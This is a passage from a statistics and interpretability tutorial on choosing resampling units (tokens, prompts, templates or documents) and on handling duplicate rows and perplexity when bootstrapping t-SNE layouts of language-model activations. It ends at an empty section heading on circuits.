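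## Choosing what to resample: tokens, prompts or documents

A bootstrap imitates a new round of data collection, so it should resample the units that round would collect. Researchers who want more activations collect more texts and get all the tokens in each one. But many t-SNE datasets have one row per token, and a standard bootstrap resamples rows by default. The choice between resampling tokens and resampling texts can be enough to make the same cluster look stable or unstable.

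### Tokens from the same text

Neighbouring tokens have nearly all their preceding context in common. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how alike this makes them in five open models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. They ran 500 text samples through each model, subtracted the average activation at each position, and rescaled the results so that two identical activations would score 1 and two unrelated ones would score 0 on average. For every layer they then computed the autocorrelation

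$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_T\right]$$

where $\phi_T$ is the rescaled activation of the last token and $\phi_{T-\tau}$ that of the token $\tau$ places earlier.

In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation dies out within a few tokens. It grows with depth in all five models (less cleanly in Pythia-160M, where some curves cross), and in the deepest layers it reaches a plateau that spans the whole context. Cagnetta and Acevedo traced the plateau to an offset that all tokens in a text share. When they subtracted each text's average activation from its tokens in Gemma 2 9B, the plateau disappeared. Two tokens 200 places apart share this offset as much as two tokens 20 places apart, so picking widely spaced tokens from a text does not make them independent.

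The offset may well carry real information, such as the topic of the text, but tokens of the same text can resemble each other without any learning. Cagnetta and Acevedo also built a five-layer model for artificial sentences and measured its autocorrelation before training. It was already positive at every distance, rising from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth, because attention in an untrained model averages over the context. Training removed most of this component. A clump of tokens from one text is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a category.

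In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) tested whether the resemblance comes from sentences or from whole documents. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. After a feature became active at one token, they measured how much of the extra signal along its direction remained some tokens later. They did this at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, both on natural documents and on control texts made by joining sentences from different documents.

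The signal faded roughly as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 in the stitched ones. By those fits, the signal at a distance of 32 tokens is about a third of its value at one token in a natural document, but 4% or 5% in a stitched one. So most of the long-range dependence comes from the document, and a bootstrap that drew single sentences would miss it.

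The largest figure in this literature comes from *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B using feature extractors trained at about half depth (layers 12 and 15). It found that the 500 preceding tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. This figure measures how well the best combination of all 500 earlier activations reproduces the token's activation, so it is not a correlation of 0.8 between tokens. Some of the fit comes simply from using so many vectors. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of a vector with no preferred direction. The 80% is strong evidence of dependence, but the calculation of effective sample size below needs a different quantity.

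### Positions, templates and near-copies

The distribution of rows also depends on their position in the text. Lubana and colleagues found that the estimated number of directions in which activations vary rose steadily through the text. When they shuffled the tokens' activations within each text, the estimate stayed nearly constant. The similarity between tokens a fixed distance apart also changed with position. A table that includes both early and late tokens therefore mixes several distributions, which t-SNE may plot separately.

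The first token is the extreme case. In the models that Cagnetta and Acevedo studied, the first token of every text has an activation norm ten to a hundred times that of ordinary tokens. In Qwen3-8B, from the middle layers on, a text sometimes has a second such token, often a digit. If an analyst leaves these tokens in, the plot may show a cluster with one member from every prompt, which no bootstrap over prompts can break up. Colouring the points by position would reveal that the cluster's members share a position.

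Fixed wording has a similar effect. In a model where each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, prompts that open with the same words have the same activations for those words, apart from rounding. If 100 prompts begin with the same ten-token instruction, the table contains ten rows repeated 100 times each, and t-SNE will tend to draw ten tight clumps. These clumps will also come back in every resample, and they reflect how someone wrote the prompts.

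Dependence between prompts is harder to spot when the wording varies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that test prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so a model's responses within a family are correlated. Activations are also correlated if the prompts differ only in a name or a number. Collections of web text can also include the same article more than once, with small edits. A bootstrap over prompts treats ten paraphrases of one question as ten independent observations.

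### Exam questions in a t-SNE plot

Plots in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) show the dependence. Ordinary sparse autoencoders tend to learn features about single tokens, such as a capital letter at the start of a sentence. Bhalla and colleagues wanted features that follow the subject of a text. They split a dictionary of about 16,000 features into high-level features (a fifth of the total) and low-level features (the rest). They then added a term to the training objective that rewards the high-level features for being similar at adjacent tokens of the same text and different between texts.

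The plots use questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, run through Pythia-160M. Each point is one of the last 20 tokens of a question, placed by t-SNE using features computed from the token's layer-8 activations. The points in the same layout are coloured by exam subject, by the question they came from, and by part of speech. They cluster by subject and also by individual question when t-SNE uses the high-level features, and more by part of speech when it uses the low-level features. A comparison autoencoder without the extra training term gives clear clusters for parts of speech and hardly any for subjects or questions.

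Many of the clusters in the high-level layout thus consist of tokens from a single question. Bhalla and colleagues say so and interpret it as information about context. Without the question colours, a reader could mistake the same clump of 20 points for a category. Colouring by subject doesn't prevent this, because every question belongs to one subject, and a clump from one question therefore has a single colour even if the features encode nothing about subjects. The plot is evidence that the features encode subject only if different questions from the same subject cluster together. Bhalla and colleagues report such clustering too, and support it with probes.

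These plots show features, and the training term pushed tokens of the same text together, so the clusters overstate how strongly the raw activations would cluster. The size of the effect depends on details of the training. When Bhalla and colleagues dropped the comparison between texts and kept only a reward for similar neighbours, probe accuracy fell by 0.10 for the question and 0.07 for the subject. When they compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier token instead of the previous one, accuracy rose by 0.11 for the question but fell by 0.02 for the subject.

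Luo and colleagues made a similar plot from 100 questions in five subjects, again with the last 20 tokens of each, and included the raw activations for comparison. Their own method gives each feature a running value

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the feature's response at the current token and $\lambda$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. One of the slow features they list for Gemma-2-2B has a $\lambda$ of about 0.92, so each token inherits 92% of the previous token's value. They report that the slowest features form clearer subject regions than the raw activations do. But neighbouring tokens are alike by construction here, and with colours for subjects only, a reader can't see how many questions make up each region. Their probe is better evidence, because they kept whole source documents out of the training data and tested on those.

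t-SNE's own arithmetic favours such clumps. Take a constructed table of the same size, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, where every token is equally near to the 19 others from its prompt and equally far from the remaining 1,980. At a perplexity of 30, the entropy condition puts about 95% of each token's affinity on its own prompt. At a perplexity just above 19, nearly all of it goes there. An analyst who takes 20 tokens per prompt and uses ordinary settings should therefore expect clumps of single prompts whenever tokens of the same prompt are clearly closer to each other than to the rest.

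### How much information 2,000 rows carry

For an average, there is a standard formula for the cost of dependence. Suppose the data consist of $k$ prompts with $m$ tokens each. Every value has variance $\sigma^2$, two tokens of the same prompt have correlation $r$, and tokens of different prompts are independent. The sum over one prompt then has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

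because there are $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs to add up. Dividing by the number of rows gives the variance of the overall average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

The first factor is the value we would get if the rows were independent. The factor in brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the design effect.

In a constructed example with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each and a correlation of 0.5 between tokens in the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 2,000 tokens therefore carry as much information about an average as about 190 independent tokens (2,000/10.5). A bootstrap that draws single tokens would underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 3.2.

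Using more tokens per prompt would barely increase the effective sample size. As $m$ grows, it approaches $k/r$, which is 200 in this example, so even prompts of a thousand tokens would add fewer than ten effective rows. Adding another 100 prompts would double the effective sample size.

Weaker correlations also matter when the groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one.

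An analyst can estimate $r$ for a table of activations by subtracting the overall mean from every row, averaging the dot products between different tokens of the same prompt, and dividing by the average squared length of a row. The closest published counterpart to $r$ is the height of Cagnetta and Acevedo's plateau. Since the plateau rises with depth, the same prompts are probably equivalent to fewer independent rows in a late layer than in an early one.

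Even so, a single value of $r$ summarizes all directions of the activation space. In Bhalla and colleagues' features, the directions that follow the subject change slowly within a question, while those that follow the part of speech change from token to token. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026), a study of 202 conversations with language models, found that dependence between turns also differs radically with the kind of quantity measured. A split between nouns and verbs may therefore rest on far more independent evidence than a split between topics in the same plot. The design effect shows how badly the number of rows can overstate the independent evidence, but it applies to averages. No comparable formula exists for clusters in a t-SNE layout, so the analyst still has to resample.

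### A cluster made of one prompt

Suppose one of the 100 prompts is unusual, perhaps the only one in French, and its 20 tokens form a separate cluster in the plot. The analyst wants to know whether the cluster is stable.

If the bootstrap draws 2,000 single tokens, each draw has a 99% chance of missing the odd prompt, so the chance that all of them miss it is $0.99^{2000}$, or about 2 in a billion. A typical resample includes about 13 of the prompt's 20 tokens, some more than once (repeated rows cause separate problems in t-SNE). Those tokens are enough for the island to reappear almost every time, so after a thousand resamples it will look like one of the most reliable features of the data.

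If the bootstrap instead draws 100 whole prompts, it misses the odd one with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. The island is then absent from more than a third of the resamples, which shows that it depends on a single prompt. The token-level bootstrap could not have shown this.

An analyst can easily miss this warning, however. Whenever the odd prompt is drawn, all 20 of its tokens come with it, and the island reappears in full. If the analyst scores the cluster only in resamples that contain its points, which seems fair, the cluster will return every time. The 37% also does not depend on the activations, since every prompt has the same chance of being left out. The analyst therefore has to count the prompts behind each cluster directly.

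A few more prompts are enough to make the cluster almost always present:

| Prompts that supply the cluster, out of 100 | Chance that a prompt-level bootstrap draws none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.003% |

When a cluster contains tokens from five or more prompts, the analyst learns very little from its absence in a resample. It is more useful to check whether tokens from different prompts still end up together, which can't be checked with a single prompt, however often it is drawn.

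Counting the prompts in a cluster can mislead if one prompt supplies most of the points. For example, a cluster of 25 points might have 20 from one prompt and one from each of five others. The count is six, but the effective number of prompts, defined as the inverse of the sum of the squared shares, is 1/(0.8² + 5 × 0.04²), or about 1.5. Near-copies should also count as one prompt. If ten of the 100 prompts are paraphrases of the same French question, the prompt-level bootstrap leaves out all ten only about 3 times in 100,000, so it almost never tests whether the cluster depends on that question. The token-level bootstrap has the same problem with tokens from a single prompt.

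### Drawing whole groups

The remedy is a group bootstrap. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes one for an experiment that tested each item under several conditions. The researchers drew items with replacement until they had as many as in the original set, kept every observation from each drawn item, and recomputed their statistics. They repeated this 1,000 times. For activations, the item is a prompt or a document, and all of its rows stay together.

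This method assumes that the groups are independent draws from the population of interest, but it assumes nothing about dependence inside a group. The correlation can fade with distance, stay constant or change with position, and the analyst doesn't have to estimate $r$. Groups of very different sizes cause problems, because the number of rows varies between resamples and a few long documents can dominate the layout. Taking the same number of tokens from each text, as Bhalla and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

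The choice matters more in some cases than in others. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranks language models on 1,200 comparisons between research proposals, grouped into 200 sets of six that share the same background literature. Resampling whole sets instead of single comparisons made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider. By the design-effect formula, this corresponds to a within-set correlation of only about 0.05 to 0.12. The models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 group resamples. An analyst can't know in advance whether the effect will be this mild or as severe as in the French example, but the group bootstrap is safe in both cases if there are enough groups.

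*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) describes a two-stage variant for texts from a set of people. The analyst draws people with replacement, then draws with replacement from each drawn person's texts. This is more conservative than the one-stage version because it reflects chance in both steps. It makes sense for activations if the tokens in the table are a random selection from each document. It makes less sense for the last 20 tokens of a question, since a new round of data collection would take the last 20 tokens again.

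Some analysts, including Liu and Wu, and Raja and Vats, avoid the problem by keeping one vector per text, so resampling rows is the same as resampling prompts. This approach can't show how activations change within a text, and it doesn't account for texts that share a template or are copies of each other.

### Blocks within long documents

If a researcher has only a few texts, such as three novels or one long transcript, there are too few whole documents to resample, and the usual substitute is a block bootstrap. The researcher cuts each document into runs of consecutive tokens, draws runs with replacement, and puts their rows into the new table. (*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* uses "block bootstrap" for drawing whole conversations, which is a group bootstrap.) The activations should come from the intact document, because running the model again on shuffled blocks would give each token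 a context that nobody wrote, as in Luo and colleagues' stitched texts.

The method preserves the dependence between neighbours within each block. It assumes that blocks are mostly independent of each other and that the text's statistical properties stay much the same from beginning to end. Neither assumption fits activations well. The offset that Cagnetta and Acevedo found does not shrink with distance, so in deep layers two blocks from the same novel remain related however long the blocks are. Lubana and colleagues' results on position are evidence against the second assumption, at least over the first several hundred tokens.

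Block resampling can still show whether a cluster depends on one passage. Suppose a researcher cuts a novel into 200 blocks and finds a cluster that comes from a single dinner scene. Counting the blocks behind each cluster would reveal this, just as counting prompts would. But a cluster that survives resampling is stable only for this novel. To say anything about novels in general, the researcher would need more of them, and could then resample novels first and blocks within each novel next.

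### Drawing templates

For prompts built from templates, the group to resample is a template together with all the prompts made from it. With ten templates of ten prompts each, a template-level bootstrap leaves out a given template with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. A cluster that exists only because of one template's wording disappears from about a third of these resamples, whereas it would almost never disappear in a bootstrap over prompts.

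The right level to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model separates history questions from law questions, testing it again would mean using new questions in new wording, so the templates should vary too. If the claim concerns one fixed test format, the questions should vary but the format can stay the same. Conditions that an experimenter chose deliberately, such as the steering settings in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also stay fixed because the claim is about those conditions.

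Prompts can also belong to two groupings at once, such as topic and template. If 20 topics each appear in the same five templates, resampling one grouping leaves every member of the other in place. The simplest solution is to run both bootstraps and report the cluster's weaker result. Any null data need the same structure, since artificial rows without prompts or templates would look smoother than real ones.

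Resampling by template requires several templates. If there is only one, every resample contains it, so a cluster caused by its wording will pass the check each time.

### Too few groups

Resampling larger units solves the problem of dependence but leaves fewer units to draw from. Five templates give only 126 different resamples, ignoring order. A resample contains between three and four of the five templates on average, so its plot covers a noticeably narrower range of prompts than the original. As with the five prompts earlier, the bootstrap also understates the variance of an average by a fifth.

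Studies of language models often have only a few groups. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) compares chains of conversation between pairs of models, and some of its comparisons involve only five pair configurations. A two-stage bootstrap, which resamples configurations and then conversations within them, gave intervals about 1.5 times as wide as a bootstrap over single conversations. The two-stage bootstrap is clearly better than ignoring the groups, but five configurations give only a rough estimate of how much configurations vary.

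*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked* (2026) shows how correcting for a small number of groups can change a regression's p-value. The study groups its data by 22 tasks, each with several paraphrases, languages and repeated runs. Statisticians typically recommend a correction when there are fewer than about 30 groups, because the usual formula can then overstate the certainty of a result. The researchers used a wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps the groups in place and randomly flips the signs of each group's residuals, the parts of the data that the regression doesn't explain. This raised the p-value for the main result from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which is still far below the usual thresholds.

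This correction works by flipping residuals, which a t-SNE layout doesn't have, so it has no direct equivalent for clusters in a plot. With five or ten groups, it is more informative to leave out one group at a time, rerun t-SNE on the rest, and inspect each result. If a cluster vanishes when one template is missing, the analyst knows which template to examine. The threshold of 30 comes from work on standard errors and may not apply to layouts either.

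### Prompts that do not represent the claim

Resampling cannot add texts that the researcher never collected, whichever unit is resampled. Luo and colleagues took their questions from five MMLU subjects, chosen to cover distinct areas: abstract algebra, astronomy, business ethics, computer security and European history. If these subjects formed five clean clusters, each drawn from about 20 questions, the clusters would easily pass a group bootstrap over questions. But MMLU has 52 other subjects, including other kinds of history and mathematics, and points from those might fill the gaps between the clusters. The separation would then be specific to five distant subjects, and would be little evidence about whether the model sorts knowledge into subjects in general.

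Resampling subjects would not solve this, since five subjects are too few and were not chosen at random. The researcher would have to add questions from neighbouring subjects and see whether the gaps remain.

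## Drawing the resamples and re-running t-SNE

Drawing prompts with replacement and re-running t-SNE on the resulting table works badly because the table contains exact copies of some rows. In t-SNE, a copy is a neighbour at distance zero from the original row and can account for most of that row's affinity. Copies are harmless when computing an average, which just counts the same value twice.

### Copies at distance zero

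A bootstrap sample leaves out any given row about 37% of the time, as happened to the French prompt in the previous section, so about 63% of the original rows appear at least once. For example, a bootstrap sample of 2,000 rows contains about 1,264 distinct ones. In a sample of $n$ rows, the chance that a drawn row has at least one other copy is $1-(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is also about 0.63. If the analyst draws whole prompts, drawing a prompt twice duplicates all its tokens.

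A constructed extreme case shows how much this matters. Take 2,000 rows from a Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The squared distances from one row to the others average about 2,000 and vary by only about 77. Now give one row a single copy and set the perplexity to 30. If the row gives a share $w$ of its affinity to the copy and divides the rest evenly among the other 1,998 rows, the perplexity condition is

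$$-w\log_2 w-(1-w)\log_2(1-w)+(1-w)\log_2 1998=\log_2 30$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.64$, and allowing for the small differences among the other distances hardly changes it. Each of the other rows gets about 0.02% of the affinity.

The copy takes affinity from the other rows and also makes t-SNE nearly insensitive to the differences between them. In a table without copies, the search would choose a bandwidth of about 3, and the 30 nearest rows would hold roughly 80% of the affinity. With so much weight on the copy, the search has to widen the bandwidth to about 11 to reach a perplexity of 30. The 30 nearest other rows then hold about 1% of the affinity in total.

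The damage is smaller in most software. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that most implementations keep three times as many nearest neighbours per row as the perplexity and set the row's other affinities to zero. With 90 neighbours, 89 replaces 1,998 in the equation, and the copy's share falls to about 0.39.

In the version without this cut-off, about 42% of all the affinity in a bootstrap sample is between rows and their own copies (including rows drawn three or more times). The layout will tend to show tight pairs and triples that no fresh sample would contain. Copies can also blur real groups. In the earlier example with 768 dimensions and two groups whose centres are 10 apart, a row's affinity for a typical member of its own group is over 100 times its affinity for a typical member of the other group if the row has no copy, but only about 1.7 times if it has one. An analyst who saw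 this blurring in the resamples might wrongly conclude that the groups were unstable.

Reducing the data with PCA first makes the problem milder. The Gaussian is an extreme case because its rows are almost equally far apart, and distances vary more in fewer dimensions. With 2,000 rows from a Gaussian in 50 dimensions, the copy's share is still 0.59, but the 30 nearest other rows get about 8% of the affinity instead of 1%. In ten dimensions, the copy's share falls to 0.40. Activations that vary mostly along a few leading components should behave more like the ten-dimensional case, even if the analyst keeps 50 components.

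### Ways to avoid copies

The simplest remedy is to discard the duplicate rows that the bootstrap draws. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes clusterboot, a function by Christian Hennig that tests clusters by resampling. By default, it uses each drawn row only once, however often the bootstrap draws it. This leaves a random subset of about 63% of the rows, so the method is a form of subsampling.

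Subsampling leaves the analyst free to choose the size of the subset, and the case of an average suggests a good choice. If a value has variance $\sigma^2$ across $n$ rows, the average of $m$ rows drawn without replacement varies around the full average with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

With half the rows, this variance equals $\sigma^2/n$, the same as for an ordinary bootstrap. A bootstrap that drops duplicate rows keeps about 63% of the data, which gives only $0.58\,\sigma^2/n$ and makes the standard error of an average about 24% too small. Clusterboot also uses half the data by default when it draws subsets. The formula also applies when resampling whole prompts or documents, with $n$ as the number of groups. It does not apply exactly to clusters in a layout, but it gives a reason to prefer half-samples to a bootstrap without duplicates.

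A third option is to keep the copies but move them slightly apart by adding a little random noise to every row. The clusterboot function can do this after the bootstrap, which helps clustering methods that have trouble with exact duplicates. R Documentation reports that the bootstrap with noise, the plain bootstrap and subsets often give similar results.

In many dimensions, however, adding noise barely helps with t-SNE, because of the shift invariance described earlier. In the Gaussian example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction adds about 500 to every squared distance. The squared distance to the copy rises from 0 to about 500, and those to the other rows rise from about 2,000 to about 2,500. The gap doesn't change, so the affinities are nearly the same. Even noise with twice the standard deviation of the data would typically leave the copy with about half of the affinity.

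Half-samples of whole prompts or documents, drawn without replacement, are therefore the best default for t-SNE. They add no copies to those already in the original table, such as the repeated instruction tokens discussed in the previous section. Two half-samples share about half their texts, so the analyst can compare the runs with each other as well as with the original plot.

### Perplexity in a smaller sample

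A fixed perplexity covers a larger share of the rows in a half-sample than in the full sample. A perplexity of 30 corresponds to 1.5% of 2,000 rows but 3% of 1,000. This affects small clusters first. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 texts form a cluster, spaced as evenly as the 20 tokens of a prompt in the previous section's constructed table. At a perplexity of 30, about 95% of each text's affinity again goes to the rest of its cluster. In a half-sample with ten of these texts, that share drops to 84%. Halving the perplexity to 15 raises it to 94%.

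*Topeax* (2026) tests methods for finding topics in text on samples as small as 250 posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts from 20 discussion groups. A sample of 250 contains about a dozen posts per group, so a perplexity of 30 would span more than two groups. If clusters merged at that size, it would be hard to tell whether they merged because there was less data or because the neighbourhoods were wider relative to the groups.

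One solution is to keep the ratio of perplexity to sample size constant. *Efficient and Robust Bayesian Selection of Hyperparameters in Dimension Reduction for Visualization* (2023) divides the perplexity by the number of points to compare full datasets with subsamples. Large-sample theory is less definite. *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE* (2024) derives the bandwidths that t-SNE approaches as the dataset grows, provided that the perplexity grows faster than $\log n$ and more slowly than $n$. This condition excludes both a constant perplexity and one exactly proportional to the sample size. As a loose guide, halving a dataset of 2,000 rows would mean lowering a perplexity of 30 to between 15 and 27.

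Rescaling the perplexity makes sense for tables with one row per text, because a half-sample then removes about half of each point's neighbours. It makes less sense if the original perplexity was already low. Raja and Vats's value of 3 would become 1.5, which might make t-SNE break any dataset into fragments. The analyst should then first raise the perplexity for the full table and see whether the clusters remain.

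In tables with many tokens per prompt, by contrast, the perplexity should stay as it is. If the analyst draws 50 of 100 prompts, each with 20 tokens, every token keeps its 19 siblings. With the same even spacing and a perplexity of 30, the share of a token's affinity that goes to its siblings only falls from 95% to 94%, so there is almost nothing to correct. Lowering the perplexity to 15 would give the siblings all of the affinity, and the layout would split into a separate group for each prompt.

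### When the bootstrap itself fails

Statisticians already knew that copies can break methods based on nearest neighbours. Abadie and Imbens (2008), in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*, studied a common way of estimating a treatment's effect, by comparing each treated person with the most similar untreated people, and vice versa, and averaging the differences. They proved that the standard bootstrap is in general not valid for this estimate, even with a single continuous background variable. In their simulations, bootstrap confidence intervals missed their stated coverage, as the theory predicts.

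In a resample, a person's best match may be missing or may appear three times, so the matching no longer works as it did in the original data. More data does not fix this, because the share of copies stays the same. Very small subsamples avoid the problem, even when drawn with replacement, because a sample much smaller than the square root of $n$ will rarely contain the same person twice. Abadie and Imbens list subsampling among the valid alternatives.

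Lin and Han (2024), in *On the consistency of bootstrap for matching estimators*, proved that the standard bootstrap does work if the number of matches per person grows with the sample at a suitable rate, and that it fails only because researchers keep this number fixed. Their result doesn't show that a higher perplexity would fix the bootstrap for t-SNE, because a matching estimator weights every match equally, while t-SNE gives far more weight to the nearest row. In the 1,000-dimensional example, raising the perplexity from 30 to 100 only lowers the copy's share from 0.64 to 0.48.

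Resampling can also be unreliable when the data have many dimensions. In *Can We Trust the Bootstrap in High-Dimensions?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2018) examined linear regression where the number of variables is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. Drawing whole observations with replacement gave confidence intervals that were much too wide, while resampling the residuals gave intervals that were too narrow. Activation tables often have similar proportions. Liu and Wu's BERT table, for example, has 800 sentences and 768 dimensions. A bootstrap sample from it would contain about 506 distinct sentences, which can vary in at most 505 directions, whereas the full table can vary in all 768. A half-sample of 400 sentences can vary in at most 399. Keeping only the leading 50 components before t-SNE removes most of this problem, provided those components are themselves stable.

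None of these results concerns t-SNE layouts, and no theorem shows that half-samples give the right amount of variation for them. The analyst can at least test whether a resampling scheme imitates fresh data. Dilworth, Davis and Lawson (2024), in *Valid Bootstraps for Network Embeddings with Applications to Network Visualisation*, designed such a test for networks, where a researcher usually has only one to resample. They place the observed network and a resampled one in a shared space, so that every node has two positions, and measure the overall difference between the two sets of positions. Then they swap the two positions of randomly chosen nodes many times and recompute the difference. If the resample is as good as a fresh network, swapping should not systematically change the difference, and the p-values over many trials should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many small p-values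 mean that the resamples differ from real data, and too many large ones mean that they imitate the observed network too closely.

Existing network bootstraps failed this test. Dilworth and colleagues proposed a new one that averages each node's connections with those of its nearest neighbours and then draws new connections from the averages. It passed in many simulated and real cases, but using too few neighbours made the resamples too similar to the observed network, and using too many mixed in nodes that behaved differently. The new bootstrap also underestimated how much some simple statistics vary, such as the average number of connections per node, so a resampling scheme that suits one purpose may not suit another.

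Their method doesn't transfer directly, because activations have no connections to redraw, but the idea of the test does. An analyst with enough texts can set half aside, resample the other half, and check whether plots of the resamples look like the plot of the first half. A bootstrap that keeps duplicate texts would fail any version of this check that compares nearest neighbours, because fresh texts rarely match each other exactly.

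### Separating the sources of variation

When a cluster changes between two runs, the cause may be the texts, the starting positions or a setting. An analyst who changes everything at once can't tell which. Suppose a cluster splits in two in 30 out of 100 runs, each with a new half-sample and a new random start. The split might depend on which texts are in the sample, or t-SNE might get stuck in a poor layout 30% of the time regardless of which texts are sampled.

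A crossed design separates these explanations by running every half-sample from every random start. Ten half-samples and ten starts again give 100 runs. A total of 30 splits could have either cause. If three half-samples split from all ten starts and the other seven never split, the cause is in the texts, and the analyst should look for texts that those three half-samples share or lack. If every half-sample splits from about three starts, the cause is in the optimisation, and collecting more texts would not help.

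The same approach extends to the perplexity and the type of initialisation:

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions | Texts and perplexity | Gradient descent stopping in different layouts |
| Texts | Starting position of each text, and perplexity | Dependence on the sample |
| Perplexity | Texts and starting positions | Clusters that exist only at one neighbourhood size |
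| Random start or PCA start | Texts and perplexity | An arrangement that comes from the start |

For the second row, reusing the seed is not enough, because software generally assigns random starting positions in row order. If the analyst keeps the seed at 42 but draws a new half-sample, the text that was in row 17 may now be in row 9 and get a different starting position. The comparison would then mix the effect of the sample with the effect of the starting positions. The analyst can instead draw one starting position for each text in the full table, store it, and reuse it whenever that text appears. scikit-learn accepts a table of starting positions in place of a seed.

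Runs that initialize t-SNE with PCA need separate treatment because they can hide instability. The leading components usually change little between half-samples, so each text starts in nearly the same place every time, apart from a possible mirror image. A gap caused by those starting positions will then appear in every run, even though it might have closed with a different initialization.

But random starts can split real groups too, so a cluster that returns from PCA starts and breaks up from random ones may still be real. To find out, the analyst can check whether the pieces share many nearest neighbours in the activations, as the divided natural killer cells did in the biology example. If they do, the random start caused the break. If they share hardly any, the PCA start may have placed two separate groups side by side.

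Each rerun should also repeat the steps before t-SNE, including PCA. A new collection of texts would produce slightly different components. If the analyst fits PCA once to the full table and reuses the same 50 components for each half-sample, the reruns can't show how much a cluster depends on those components.

Ten half-samples, ten random starts and three perplexities make 300 runs. PCA starts add only 30, because each half-sample has one PCA start at each perplexity. Running all 330 is feasible for tables of a few thousand rows, but ten half-samples give only a rough idea of how the choice of sample affects the results. R Documentation recommends 100 resamples but notes that fewer can still be informative. It makes sense to run the crossed design first and then, if the sample turns out to matter most, draw 100 half-samples at one perplexity.

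The perplexities should cover a wide range, since the best value can be far above the default. For a network of 242 people in a French primary school, Dilworth and colleagues chose the perplexity by checking whether t-SNE put people with overlapping uncertainty near each other. The best value was about 125, give or take 75. At a low perplexity, but not at the best one, t-SNE placed one pupil far from others whose bootstrap uncertainty overlapped with that pupil's.

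### What studies of seeds and settings have found

In *Visualizing the Stability of 2D Point Sets from Dimensionality Reduction Techniques*, Reinbold, Kumpf and Westermann (2020) varied the configuration of t-SNE to produce an ensemble of layouts of data from neural network layers. They took small sets of neighbours from one layout and checked how close together the same points were in the others. Checking every set would take far too long, so they considered only sets made up of the points nearest to some location in the plane. This reduces the number of sets to roughly the number of points times the size of a set.

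The ensemble exposed several features that a reader of a single plot would probably have trusted. Reinbold and colleagues found points that t-SNE had misplaced, and a small group that was attached to the end of a crescent-shaped cluster in one layout but detached from it in most of the others. Some bands of points lay next to each other only by chance, while others were repeatedly neighbours. The ensemble therefore gave some meaning to the distances between clusters, which a single t-SNE plot can't do. Because every layout shows the same points, the method tests t-SNE and its settings but not the choice of inputs.

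Seeds alone seem to matter little for close neighbours. In *XCVATR*, a study of mutations in tumours, Harmanci, Harmanci and colleagues (2022) ran t-SNE 100 times with different seeds on 1,170 cells from a brain tumour. They counted how many different cells appeared in each cell's neighbourhood over all the runs. The average was between one and three at each neighbourhood size, compared with as many as 60 for small neighbourhoods after they shuffled the cells' identities. For neighbourhoods of more than a quarter of the cells, the real and shuffled data gave similar results, so they conclude that clumps this large may not be reproducible between runs.

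The result for small neighbourhoods is convincing, but the result for large ones may be an artefact of the measure. The reported values suggest that the measure divides the number of different cells by the neighbourhood size. With 1,170 cells and neighbourhoods of 300, that ratio cannot exceed 3.9, even if every run arranges the cells at random. Real and shuffled data would then look alike at this size, however stable the layouts were. Testing a large cluster would require a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

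In the largest study of text layouts, *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*, Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024) computed 38,941 layouts from three collections of texts, using six ways of turning texts into vectors and four layout methods, including t-SNE and UMAP. They then compared 42,817 pairs of layouts that differed in only one respect: the amount of noise in the word counts, one step in one setting, or the seed. Of the t-SNE settings they varied, perplexity had the largest effect, ahead of the learning rate and the number of iterations. t-SNE also preserved close neighbours across seeds far better than the other methods, which Atzberger and colleagues see as evidence against the common view that t-SNE layouts are unstable.

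That conclusion holds for small changes but is weaker as a general statement. The study varied perplexity from 5 to 55 in steps of 10 and compared only consecutive values, so it never compared a layout at 5 with one at 55. The noise altered the word counts but kept every document, which is a milder test than drawing a new sample of texts. The study used scikit-learn 1.2.1 and does not list initialisation among the settings it varied. If it kept the default PCA initialisation, the strong agreement between seeds would be unsurprising.

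### The same question for circuits

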